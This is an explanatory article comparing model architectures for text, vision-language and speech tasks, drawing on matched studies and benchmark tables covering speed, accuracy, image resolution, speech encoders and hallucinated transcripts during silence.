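*Return of the Encoder* (Elfeki, Liu and Voegele, 2025) compared the two families at 330 million parameters, a size that can run on a phone or laptop. The decoder-only model had 48 layers, and the encoder-decoder model had 32 in the encoder and 12 in the decoder. The inputs were 512 tokens long and the outputs at most 128.

| Processor | First token, decoder-only | First token, encoder-decoder | Tokens per second, decoder-only | Tokens per second, encoder-decoder |
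|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 149 ms | 86 ms | 9.7 | 37.4 |
| Laptop processor | 2,242 ms | 1,591 ms | 4.0 | 15.3 |
| NPU | 358 ms | 189 ms | 26.5 | 123.8 |

The encoder-decoder model produced the first token 29% to 47% sooner than the decoder-only model, and later tokens 3.8 to 4.7 times as fast. On the laptop processor, a 128-token answer would take about 10 seconds instead of 34.

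Elfeki and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the encoder-decoder model processing its input only once, while a decoder-only model does redundant work, but their own figures contradict this. On the laptop processor, the decoder-only model took 2,242 milliseconds to produce the first token but only about 250 for each later one, so it can't have been reprocessing the whole input each time.

The number of layers better explains the speed-up. In the encoder-decoder model, each new token passes through 12 layers instead of the decoder-only model's 48, a fourfold reduction that is close to the measured speed-up. Input tokens pass through 32 layers instead of 48, which roughly accounts for the faster first token. A decoder-only model with fewer but wider layers might also generate faster, but the study did not include one. The encoder-decoder model used only 11% to 16% less memory for sequences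 of 4,096 tokens.

The encoder-decoder model was also more accurate on most tasks. The researchers tuned both models on each task, once using only the correct answers and once adding distillation from a 3.3B decoder-only model. GPT-4 graded the outputs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only, distilled | Encoder-decoder, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
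| Code translation | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Essay writing | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Without distillation, the results fit the textbook rule fairly well, with the decoder-only model ahead only in essay writing. That advantage is unlikely to be a fixed property of the architecture, because the encoder-decoder model also wrote better essays when the models were tuned with distillation.

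### Why most open models are decoder-only

If the families are so close in quality, something else must explain why decoder-only models dominate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to GPT's success, rather than to any inability of encoder-decoder models. GPT-3 showed that a model trained only to continue text could perform many tasks from a prompt, which gave other developers good reason to copy its design.

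Decoder-only models also did better when tested straight after pretraining. A developer who compared a new model of each type with ordinary prompts would have preferred the decoder-only one, and might never have tuned the encoder-decoder. BLOOM's developers knew that tuning could reverse the ranking, but still chose the architecture that worked best without it.

Decoder-only models are simpler to train and learn more from each text. Yi Tay, who led the work on UL2, argues in *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024) that gap-filling objectives are at a large disadvantage for the same amount of compute because they have too little "loss exposure", meaning that too few tokens count towards the loss. His argument is about the training objective, but causal language modelling, which uses every token, naturally suits a decoder-only model.

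With a single stack, developers also don't have to decide how to divide parameters and text between an encoder and a decoder. Tay points out that encoder-decoder models usually reserve a fixed number of positions for the input. If a model reserves 1,024 positions and a request has only 200 tokens, the system fills the other 824 with padding and wastes compute on them. Better software can reduce this waste. In a conversation, the division between input and output is also somewhat arbitrary, because each reply becomes part of the next input. An encoder-decoder model then processes the same words twice, first with its decoder's parameters and later with its encoder's.

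Once chatbots became the main use of language models, cache reuse was another advantage of causal attention. Tay considers the difficulty of caching an intrinsic drawback of prefix decoders, but one that developers can work around. He also sees an advantage in separate encoders. They don't have to predict the next token, so designers can shorten the input inside the encoder or use forms of attention that need less compute.

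The available software also gives developers a reason to choose decoder-only models. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. An early version of the *v1 guide* to its redesigned engine listed prefix caching as optimised but encoder-decoder models as not yet supported. A later version lists built-in support for Whisper, a speech recognition model, and directs users of other encoder-decoder models, such as BART, to plugins. Releasing an encoder-decoder model therefore creates extra work for the people who want to run it.

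Size may be another reason. Elfeki and colleagues argue that the link between encoder and decoder is a bottleneck that has kept encoder-decoder models from growing to hundreds of billions of parameters. Tay suggests that bidirectional attention helps small models a lot but is generally optional in large ones, though he says his evidence is mostly anecdotal. Zhang and colleagues found no such decline in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest models in these matched comparisons are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so either argument could still hold at greater sizes.

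Several leading laboratories do not publish the architectures of their strongest models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, describes it only as a transformer trained to predict the next token. Decoder-only models are therefore known to dominate only among models whose developers disclose the design.

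## Does the architecture of a vision-language model predict what it does well?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Its design matters most for reading documents, charts and other text in images, and less for reasoning, general questions about photographs or text-only tasks. In matched comparisons, models that process image tokens alongside the text read documents better than models that access the image through cross-attention. Models with some parameters reserved for images also read better than models without any. Neither of these design differences corresponds to the division between encoder-decoder and decoder-only models, and image resolution can matter more than either.

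### Four ways to connect an image to a language model

Most "decoder-only" vision-language models contain an image encoder, a transformer that cuts the picture into small squares called patches, lets the patches attend to one another, and produces a vector for each. *NVLM* (Dai, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls a model decoder-only if its language model takes these vectors as part of its input sequence. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) calls the same design "fully autoregressive".

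Suppose a user shows a model a bar chart of a company's yearly sales and asks, "Which year had the highest sales?"

An in-sequence model turns the chart into tokens and places them before the question. In NVLM, the image encoder turns a chart of 448 × 448 pixels into 1,024 vectors and merges every four neighbours into one, leaving 256. A small network, the projector, converts these to the width of the language model's vectors. Every layer then updates image and text tokens together, so the word "highest" in the question can attend to the bars in every layer. The bars' tokens can't attend to the question, because it comes after them.

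A cross-attention model adds layers between those of the language model. In these layers, each word attends to the image vectors, which stay outside the sequence and don't change from layer to layer. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes a typical version with one added layer after every four ordinary ones, which makes the language model about a quarter larger. Dai and colleagues compare this design to the original translation transformer, with the image in place of the foreign-language sentence.

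A full encoder-decoder model, such as T5Gemma 2, has a text encoder after the image encoder. The text encoder applies bidirectional attention to the image tokens and the question together, so the vector for a bar can depend on the word "highest". The decoder then uses the resulting vectors to write "2021".

An encoder-free model feeds the pixels almost directly to the language model. Gemma 4 12B cuts the chart into squares of 48 × 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each square is a list of 6,912 numbers, and a single matrix multiplication turns it into a token. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), this step has 35 million parameters and replaces an image encoder that had 550 million.

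| Design | Image encoder | Where words draw on the image | Can the image vectors depend on a question that follows? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sequence | yes | every layer | no | LLaVA, InternVL, Gemma 3 |
| Cross-attention | yes | the added layers | no | Flamingo, Llama 3-V |
| Full encoder-decoder | yes | every layer of both stacks | yes | T5Gemma 2 |
| Encoder-free | no | every layer | no | Fuyu, Gemma 4 12B |

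### In-sequence and cross-attention models

Comparing released models is a poor way to judge which design is better. Dai and colleagues give the example of IDEFICS-80B, a cross-attention model reputed to perform far worse than the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-13B, an in-sequence model. The two also have different language models and training data, so the gap may not be due to architecture.

Laurençon and colleagues compared the designs directly while developing Idefics2, a model with 8 billion parameters. They connected a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model in both ways and trained each version for 6,000 steps on the same amount of data. In one pair, they froze the pretrained parts and trained only the new connecting layers. In the other, they also adapted the pretrained parts with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights. The scores are averages over four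 tests covering general questions about photographs, text in photographs, questions that need outside knowledge, and captions.

| Pretrained parts | In-sequence | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 60.3 | 66.7 |
| Adapted with LoRA | 69.5 | 67.3 |

The ranking therefore depends on which parts of the models the researchers trained. With everything else frozen, the cross-attention model had 2 billion trainable parameters and the in-sequence model had only 0.7 billion. Those 0.7 billion had to make image vectors usable by a language model that had never processed any. When the language model could adapt too, the in-sequence model gained 9.2 points and the cross-attention model gained 0.6. Laurençon and colleagues first tried training all the weights fully, but the in-sequence model became unstable. Their comparison gives only an average score for each model, so it can't show which tasks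 improved.

NVLM reports results by task for much larger models. Dai and colleagues built three models from the same language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, and the same frozen image encoder, and trained them on the same data. They cut each large image into up to six tiles and added a thumbnail of the whole. The in-sequence model takes the tiles and thumbnail into its input sequence as tokens, up to 1,792 per image. The cross-attention model attends to them through ten added layers, one for every eight layers of the language model. The hybrid takes the thumbnail into its sequence and attends to the tiles through cross-attention.

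| Test | What the model has to do | In-sequence | Cross-attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | answer questions about scanned documents | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| ChartQA | answer questions about charts | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| OCRBench, out of 1,000 | read printed and handwritten text | 853 | 828 | 831 |
| TextVQA | read text in photographs | 82.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| RealWorldQA | answer questions about everyday scenes | 69.7 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
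| VQAv2 | answer general questions about photographs | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| AI2D | answer questions about school science diagrams | 85.2 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| MathVista | solve mathematics problems with figures | 65.2 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| MMMU, validation set | answer university-level questions with images | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |

The in-sequence model outperforms the cross-attention model on every test, by 9.7 points on documents, 3.1 on charts and 0.2 on general questions about photographs. It also leads by 3.6 points on RealWorldQA, so its advantage isn't limited to text.

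Dai and colleagues credit the hybrid with particularly good multimodal reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. Although the hybrid has the highest scores on MathVista and the MMMU validation set, it scored lower than the in-sequence model on the MMMU test set (53.0 versus 54.6).

The hybrid reads documents no better than the pure cross-attention model. Its sequence contains the thumbnail, but small print is illegible there, and the detailed tiles are available only through cross-attention. This suggests that the in-sequence model reads documents better because its sequence includes the detailed tiles, so every layer can process them.

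Cross-attention after every eighth layer may also be too sparse. Laurençon and colleagues cite evidence from Flamingo, an early cross-attention model, that adding these layers more often improves results. Restricting cross-attention to every sixth layer also lowered the average text score in the Gemma models converted to encoder-decoders. *CASA* (2025), which develops a more efficient form of cross-attention, reports that cross-attention models come close to in-sequence models after the same training but remain clearly behind on infographics and charts. The weakness on dense images thus recurs in a different model with different training data.

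Cross-attention takes less compute to train. With a 34-billion-parameter language model and seven image pieces per example, the cross-attention version of NVLM processed 50.6 examples per second, the hybrid 36.2 and the in-sequence version 28.8. The language model in the in-sequence version processes 2,816 tokens per example, compared with 1,024 in the cross-attention version. But cross-attention layers add parameters, 100 billion of them in the largest Llama 3-V model.

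### Text-only ability

Cross-attention models have a reputation for preserving a language model's performance on text, because developers can freeze the language model and switch off the added layers when there is no image. Llama 3-V works this way and loses no performance on text. Two in-sequence models of similar size, LLaVA-OneVision 72B and InternVL-2-Llama3-76B, lost 6.3 and 6.7 points on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

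The NVLM results show that this loss is avoidable. Dai and colleagues trained the language model in all three versions but mixed high-quality text into the last stage. The average on the same four tests rose from 79.8 for the original language model to 84.1 for the in-sequence version, 82.3 for the cross-attention version and 82.5 for the hybrid. Most of the gain was in mathematics. The training mix had many mathematics examples, so the gain probably came more from those examples than from the images or the architecture.

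Freezing the language model can also reduce accuracy on text in images. When Dai and colleagues froze it in their 72B cross-attention version during instruction tuning, the score fell from 82.9 to 76.2 on charts and from 82.9 to 76.4 on documents, but barely changed on general questions about photographs. A developer who chooses cross-attention to protect text skills may therefore lose accuracy on text in images from both the design and the freezing.

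### A full encoder-decoder and its decoder-only original

Even the cross-attention version of NVLM has no text encoder, so the closest test of a full encoder-decoder is T5Gemma 2 4B-4B, which Google converted from Gemma 3 4B. Both models use the same frozen 417-million-parameter image encoder and receive 256 tokens per image, so resolution, token count and image encoder quality can't explain the differences between them. The table gives the scores that Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues report, with a dash for each test they did not run after tuning.

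| Test | Gemma 3, before tuning | T5Gemma 2, before | Gemma 3, after tuning | T5Gemma 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 63.2 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| DocVQA | 73.0 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| InfographicVQA | 44.0 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 |
| TextVQA | 58.7 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| AI2D, diagrams | 63.1 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| MMMU | 37.9 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 63.8 | 62.7 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
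| TallyQA, counting | 42.8 | 39.6 | – | – |
| RealWorldQA | 43.5 | 46.1 | – | – |
| SpatialSense, positions of objects | 51.3 | 51.7 | – | – |
| COCO, captions | 101.8 | 105.4 | – | – |
| Average | 58.5 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 63.7 |

Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder model leads the decoder-only model by just 0.7 points on average, and nearly half of that lead comes from captioning, which is scored on a scale that runs past 100. It does better on charts, infographics and documents, and worse on counting, diagrams and general questions. After tuning, it leads on all seven remaining tests, including the diagram test, AI2D, and its lead on charts grows from 2.8 to 6.0 points. The later tests don't include the counting test, TallyQA, so it is unclear whether the encoder-decoder model still does worse there.

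The larger lead after tuning matches the text experiments, where encoder-decoder models also gained more from tuning. The way the models were pretrained on images may be another reason. The encoder received everything up to the end of the last image, and the decoder predicted the text after it. The encoder therefore didn't receive questions that followed an image, and probably learned to relate such questions to images only during tuning.

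As in the text comparisons, T5Gemma 2's additional training and different tuning make it hard to rule out causes other than architecture. More than half of T5Gemma 2's 8-point lead on VQAv2 corresponds to a fall in Gemma 3's score during tuning, perhaps because Gemma 3 learned to give longer answers than the scoring is designed for. Tuning can change a single image score by more than any difference in the table. During the same stage, T5Gemma 2 1B-1B fell from 53.1 to 28.5 on TextVQA.

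The smaller T5Gemma 2 models have no decoder-only counterparts to compare with on the image tests, because Gemma 3 270M and 1B accept only text. Before tuning, T5Gemma 2 1B-1B averaged 49.8 on these tests and the 270M-270M model averaged 35.1. Those scores show that a text-only model can learn to use images while being converted to an encoder-decoder.

Elfeki and colleagues compared an encoder-decoder model with a decoder-only model, each with 800 million parameters. The encoder-decoder model had 22 layers in each stack, the decoder-only model had 48 layers, and both were distilled from a larger model. The encoder-decoder model did better on every vision-language task they tested. This agrees with the Gemma results after tuning. Neither comparison shows that one family is consistently better at some tasks and the other family at different ones.

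### Models without an image encoder

Any benefit from an image encoder might come from its earlier training, its additional parameters, or its position in front of the language model. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, separated these by training every part of their models from scratch on shared data and counting the compute of all pretraining stages. The table shows models with a 1.7B language model and equal total compute. The last column is an average over text-only tests.

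| Model | All image tests | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centred | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, 0.4B | 44.4 | 57.2 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| Encoder-free | 39.0 | 50.7 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Encoder-free, 0.4B more parameters for all tokens | 38.6 | 48.5 | 34.2 | 29.3 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| 0.4B for image tokens only, in the first 8 layers | 45.0 | 57.0 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
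| 0.4B for image tokens only, in the last 8 layers | 35.1 | 42.6 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 49.8 |

Removing the encoder lowers scores by 13 points on text and charts but by less than one point on knowledge questions. Giving image tokens their own weights in the first eight layers recovers the average score without a separate encoder, while making the language model wider does not. The benefit therefore comes from processing that only image tokens use, early in the network. Pretraining the encoder made little difference, since encoders trained together with the language model did as well at equal total compute.

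Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, investigated why text suffers most. They measured how well a model predicts the text that accompanies an image in three conditions: with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. Two subtractions separate what the model gains from the contents of the patches and from their arrangement:

gain from contents = loss with grey image − loss with shuffled image

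gain from arrangement = loss with shuffled image − loss with real image

Shuffling the patches of an image destroys the order of the letters on a page, but leaves the blue and sand-coloured patches of a beach photograph intact. In a 323-million-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, keeping the patches of document images in order rather than shuffling them gave a gain of 0.70 nats with a frozen pretrained encoder and 0.06 nats without one. For digits in answers about documents, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it.

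Ge and colleagues attribute the encoder's advantage to its pretraining, because a copy with random starting weights didn't help. That seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, but the copy had trained on only 8 billion tokens, while Brown and colleagues' shortest runs used compute equivalent to 56 billion. A pretrained encoder may only help a model learn to read sooner. Large encoder-free models also learn to read. On the same documents, Gemma 4 12B and two other encoder-free families gained 0.53 to 0.76 nats from the arrangement, close to the 0.65 to 0.82 gained by recent models with encoders.

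Researchers disagree about whether encoder-free models catch up completely. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 11 sizes, with and without a pretrained image encoder. Both kinds predicted plain text equally well. On text that accompanies images, encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to do equally well at the largest budget, 10²¹ operations, but the gap was shrinking. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train recent flagship models. They cross first for science and mathematics material, then for charts, and much later for screenshots, documents and captions.

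The gap in their benchmark scores also narrowed as the models grew, but it remained large. On DocVQA, the encoder-free model trailed by 24 points at 6 billion parameters (15.4 to 39.6) and by 12 at 33 billion (57.0 to 68.9). The pattern was similar on ChartQA. At 33 billion parameters, the encoder-free model also trailed by 11.5 points on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, so its deficit was not only in reading.

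Brown and colleagues did not find that encoder-free models catch up. These models needed about three times as much compute as models with encoders at every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters. One likely reason for the disagreement is the size of the encoder. Chen and colleagues kept it at about 400 million parameters as the language model grew, so it made up a shrinking share of the whole, whereas Brown and colleagues enlarged it in proportion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their trends apply to an encoder of fixed size. Their crossing point may show only that a small encoder stops mattering in a large model, not that a large encoder would.

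A third study, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), reports that encoder-free models do better than models with an encoder of the same total size when both are trained from scratch. Brown and colleagues suggest that the encoder in that study learned too slowly, and that the study's measure, an average loss over plain text, mixed documents and captions, hid differences in visual ability. Experiments by Ge and colleagues show how a loss can hide such differences. During training, their encoder-free model's loss on document images fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats. Replacing the image with a grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement was in predicting language.

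Developers have not settled on whether to use encoders either. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open models to take text, images and sound without encoders. Brown and colleagues point out that Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has an image encoder.

### Resolution, image tokens and training data

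The table uses the NVLM experiments to compare the effect of architecture with that of other choices, measured by how many points each change added. The first three rows come from in-sequence models with a 34B language model, the fourth from the 72B cross-attention model, and the last from the two 72B models above.

| Change | DocVQA | ChartQA | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution tiles instead of one small image | +27.3 | +11.3 | +5.6 | −0.9 |
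| A text label before each tile | +7.2 | +5.0 | +2.1 | +2.0 |
| More varied image data in pretraining | +2.2 | +0.8 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| Tuning the language model instead of freezing it | +6.5 | +6.7 | +4.0 | +3.0 |
| In-sequence instead of cross-attention | +9.7 | +3.1 | +0.6 | +2.3 |

Resolution has by far the largest effect on performance on documents and charts. Even adding a label such as "tile 3" before each part of the image improved ChartQA scores more than the choice of architecture did. On MathVista, the choice of pretraining data mattered eight times as much as architecture. If two released models differ in resolution or data, the one with the weaker architecture could therefore easily score higher.

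The number of image tokens matters for some tasks but not others. Laurençon and colleagues used a small trainable network to compress each image from 729 tokens to 64, which raised their average score by 8.5 points, and they found no benefit from using 128. But only one of their four tests required reading. To read documents well, Idefics2 splits an image into four crops and uses a total of 320 tokens for the crops and the original. *CASA* reports that compressing image tokens significantly worsens performance on high-resolution images and text. Dai and colleagues found that a similar compression network made their model worse at transcribing scanned pages, and they suspect that the network scrambles the positions of the patches.

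Better components also help. In the Idefics2 experiments, a stronger language model of the same size added 5.1 points and a stronger image encoder added 3.3, though the stronger encoder also took larger images. When Brown and colleagues pretrained an encoder for longer, its accuracy at recognising objects, the usual measure of an encoder, rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model answered questions about images no better.

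Resolution can reverse the ranking of two designs. With one small image per question, the 34B cross-attention version of NVLM scored 62.3 on DocVQA and the in-sequence version scored 52.9. With high-resolution tiles and labels, the scores were 80.9 and 87.4. The cross-attention version had trained on twice as many examples in both cases, which may partly explain its lead with small images, but the in-sequence version gained almost twice as much from the added detail.

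## Does the architecture of a speech model predict what it does well?

A speech recogniser's accuracy depends more on having a good speech encoder than on how the decoder accesses the audio. In the closest matched comparison, models that use cross-attention and models that place the encoder's output in the decoder's own sequence score about the same on recognition and speech translation. A single stack without a speech encoder makes more recognition errors. Adding a decoder that writes token by token usually improves accuracy but makes the model slower. Some of these decoders produce far more spurious text during silence than others.

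### From sound to text

A recording reaches the network as a list of vectors, usually one for every 10 milliseconds, that describe how strong the sound is at different pitches. Ten seconds of speech give 1,000 vectors but only about 25 words of transcript, so most systems first merge neighbouring vectors. *Prepending or Cross-Attention for Speech-to-Text?* (Lam, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) merges every four vectors into one, which leaves 250.

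The transcript follows the order of the recording. Speech translation, which turns speech in one language directly into text in another, often has to change the order. The usual measure of recognition is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is an encoder-decoder model with cross-attention, much like the original translation transformer. It processes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, according to Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*

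Many newer recognisers connect a speech encoder to a decoder-only language model pretrained on large amounts of text. The encoder's vectors go into the language model's sequence before the transcript, much as image vectors do in vision-language models of the in-sequence type. An encoder-free model instead passes the merged sound vectors straight to a single stack.

Other recognisers have an encoder but no transformer decoder. Many use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which predicts a symbol or a blank for every audio vector. A fixed rule then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat". The probability of a transcript y for the audio x is the sum over all symbol sequences π that reduce to y:

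p(y | x) = Σ_π Π_t p(π_t | x)

Each factor depends on the audio but not on the symbols at other positions. The model can therefore predict all the symbols at once, which is fast, but it can't use one word of the transcript to choose the next. Transducers, a related design, add a small network that processes the text so far.

### Three designs trained on the same speech

Lam and colleagues trained three designs from scratch on two collections of speech. One contains English TED talks with translations into eight languages, and the other contains recordings in 21 languages with English translations. The models had 65 to 153 million parameters.

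The smaller models had 18 ordinary transformer layers, either in a single stack or split into 12 in the encoder and 6 in the decoder. The larger models with encoders used Conformer encoders, which add convolutions that combine neighbouring sounds, and were trained with an extra CTC loss. The larger encoder-free model had 32 ordinary layers. In the table, lower word error rates and higher BLEU scores are better. The columns for other languages show averages across Catalan, German, Spanish and French.

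| Design | Word error rate, other languages | Word error rate, English | BLEU into English | BLEU from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, cross-attention | 23.7 | 12.1 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Smaller, in-sequence | 24.7 | 12.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Smaller, encoder-free | 26.1 | 13.2 | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| Larger, cross-attention | 19.6 | 10.4 | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Larger, in-sequence | 19.9 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
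| Larger, encoder-free | 24.3 | 13.2 | 25.3 | 26.8 |

With Conformer encoders, the cross-attention and in-sequence models score within 0.3 points of each other in every column. Both encoder-free models are worse at recognition, but the smaller one translates from English as well as the others. The larger one is worse in every column, partly because it had neither Conformer layers nor the CTC loss.

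The attention mask can't explain the encoder-free models' recognition errors, because Lam and colleagues gave these models bidirectional attention over the audio, as in a prefix decoder. A causal mask raised the smaller model's error rate in the other languages from 26.1 to 28.7. The in-sequence models mostly did as well or better with a causal mask, probably because their encoders had already processed the audio in both directions.

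In an earlier study, Gupta and colleagues (2024) claimed that an encoder-free model could beat encoder-decoder models at speech recognition. But Lam and colleagues point out that the comparison was with released models, which had been trained on different data.

A single stack also needs a lot of memory and computation for long audio, because every layer compares all the audio vectors with one another. When translating the TED talks, the smaller encoder-free model used three times as much memory as the cross-attention model and generated text 17% more slowly. The in-sequence model used 1.6 times as much memory and was 4% slower.

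### What a language model adds

*Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares recognisers built on the same family of pretrained speech encoders and trained on GigaSpeech, which has 10,000 hours of transcribed English. Without a language model, CTC had a word error rate of 10.41% and a transducer 10.26%.

The researchers also connected the encoder to Qwen3 language models of six sizes. In one version, the language model generated the transcript token by token, and in the other it predicted the whole transcript in one pass using CTC.

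| Language model | Word error rate, one pass | Word error rate, token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10.57 | 9.88 |
| 4B | 10.21 | 9.65 |
| 32B | 9.94 | 9.41 |

With the 32B language model, the token-by-token version scored 1.0 point better than CTC alone. The one-pass version achieved about half of that gain, and this half must come from the language model's knowledge of text or from its extra layers. The other half came from writing one token at a time, which took 7 to 10 times as long across the six sizes.

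The one-pass version gives another measure of how much causal attention hurts accuracy. When the 4B model predicted each symbol at the position of the matching audio vector, it couldn't use later audio, and its error rate was 10.46%. Bidirectional attention lowered the rate to 10.16%. The rate was 10.21% when the model kept the causal mask but made its predictions at extra positions after the audio, where it could use all of the audio. Repeating a text prompt helps a causal model in much the same way.

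### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs a public ranking of speech recognisers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; updated March 2026) compares 86 systems. The table gives word error rates for some of the open models. Speed is the hours of audio a model transcribes in one hour, measured on short clips. "Language model" means a decoder pretrained on text, and a dash marks a result missing from the published tables.

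| Model | Decoder | Short English clips | Long English recordings | Five other languages | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | transformer | 5.42 | 9.73 | 3.83 | 525 |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | language model | 5.63 | 11.2 | – | 418 |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | language model | 5.76 | – | 5.11 | 148 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | transducer | 6.32 | 10.7 | 4.81 | 3,330 |
| Voxtral Small 24B | language model | 6.62 | – | 3.70 | 54 |
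| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40 | 12.9 | – | 2,730 |
| Whisper Large v3 | transformer | 7.44 | 11.2 | 4.81 | 146 |

In November 2025, Hugging Face's blog post *Open ASR Leaderboard* reported that speech recognisers with language-model decoders were the most accurate in English. By March 2026, a Cohere model without a pretrained language model had overtaken them by only 0.1 points, and newer models have since scored better.

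CTC models and transducers are by far the fastest. The transducer in the table also made fewer errors than Canary Qwen on long recordings, but more on short clips. Canary Qwen's speed fell from 418 to 16 on the long recordings. Commercial systems lead on long recordings and on the other languages, but the paper lists no architecture for them.

Two models of the same design can differ more in score than the leading models of different designs do. IBM's Granite Speech 4.0 1B, which has a language-model decoder, scored 5.52 on short clips, half a point better than the older and larger Granite Speech 3.3 2B. The second version of NVIDIA's Canary 1B, which expanded from 4 languages to 25, scored 0.65 points worse than the first.

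The labels also omit the difference that Lam and colleagues tested. Whisper uses cross-attention, while Meta's Omnilingual ASR puts the audio vectors in the decoder's sequence, but both are labeled as having a "transformer" decoder.

The leaderboard includes one fairly well-matched pair. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a CTC recogniser and a recogniser with a transformer decoder, both built on the same kind of pretrained speech encoder. In the five other languages, the 7B version with the decoder had an error rate of 4.39%, compared with 5.84% for the CTC recogniser, but was about a seventh as fast. Its decoder was not a pretrained language model, so a decoder can evidently help without that pretraining.

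Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warn in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that developers can also tune their models to public tests. In 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private test sets covering five accents to the Open ASR Leaderboard, and in November it added Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*). Hugging Face acknowledges in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* that training on similar data from the same suppliers could still give a model an advantage.

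### Rare words and punctuation

A decoder that has learned which words are likely should help when the sound is ambiguous. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Its test has 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that a program would need transcribed exactly, such as file paths and phone numbers. Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet TDT v3 both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper transcribed 87.3% of the values correctly, compared with 78.8% for Parakeet. Whisper's full decoder may be the reason, but Whisper also has more than twice as many parameters and was trained on different data.

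Knowing which words are likely can also lead a model to replace a rare word with a common one. As *Granite-speech* (2025) describes, IBM trains the speech encoder of its Granite models with CTC, so the encoder can produce a draft transcript by itself. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) has the language model check this draft and write its own transcript only if it rejects the draft. In some cases, including one with the Latin words "tanquam sponsus", the accepted draft was more accurate than what the language model wrote from scratch. Accepting nearly every draft made the system 4.4 times as fast and increased its word error rate by 12%.

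The leaderboard can't be used to compare models on punctuation, because Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation and capital letters before scoring. Some recognisers produce neither, which may be due more to their training transcripts than to their decoders, since a model can't learn punctuation from transcripts that have none.

### Text invented during silence

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that Whisper Large v3 produced text for 99.97% of clips in a collection of city noises, compared with 13.52% for a CTC recogniser. Whisper transcribed over half the clips as "so". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives the rate in that study as 40.3%. The result therefore depends heavily on the recordings and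 settings.

Ginjala and colleagues found large differences among decoders that write token by token when they inserted silence into recordings, although any such decoder could in principle continue a plausible sentence without support from the audio. The error rates of Qwen3 ASR and Canary Qwen barely rose, while those of Whisper and Granite Speech rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. Granite Speech has a language-model decoder, as Qwen3 ASR and Canary Qwen do, but it compresses the audio much more before passing it to the decoder.

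Ginjala and colleagues also blanked out parts of recordings. Whisper added 51,797 words to its transcripts, 86% of them in repetition loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of". The language-model decoders added 38 times fewer, though Granite's strong compression caused some loops.

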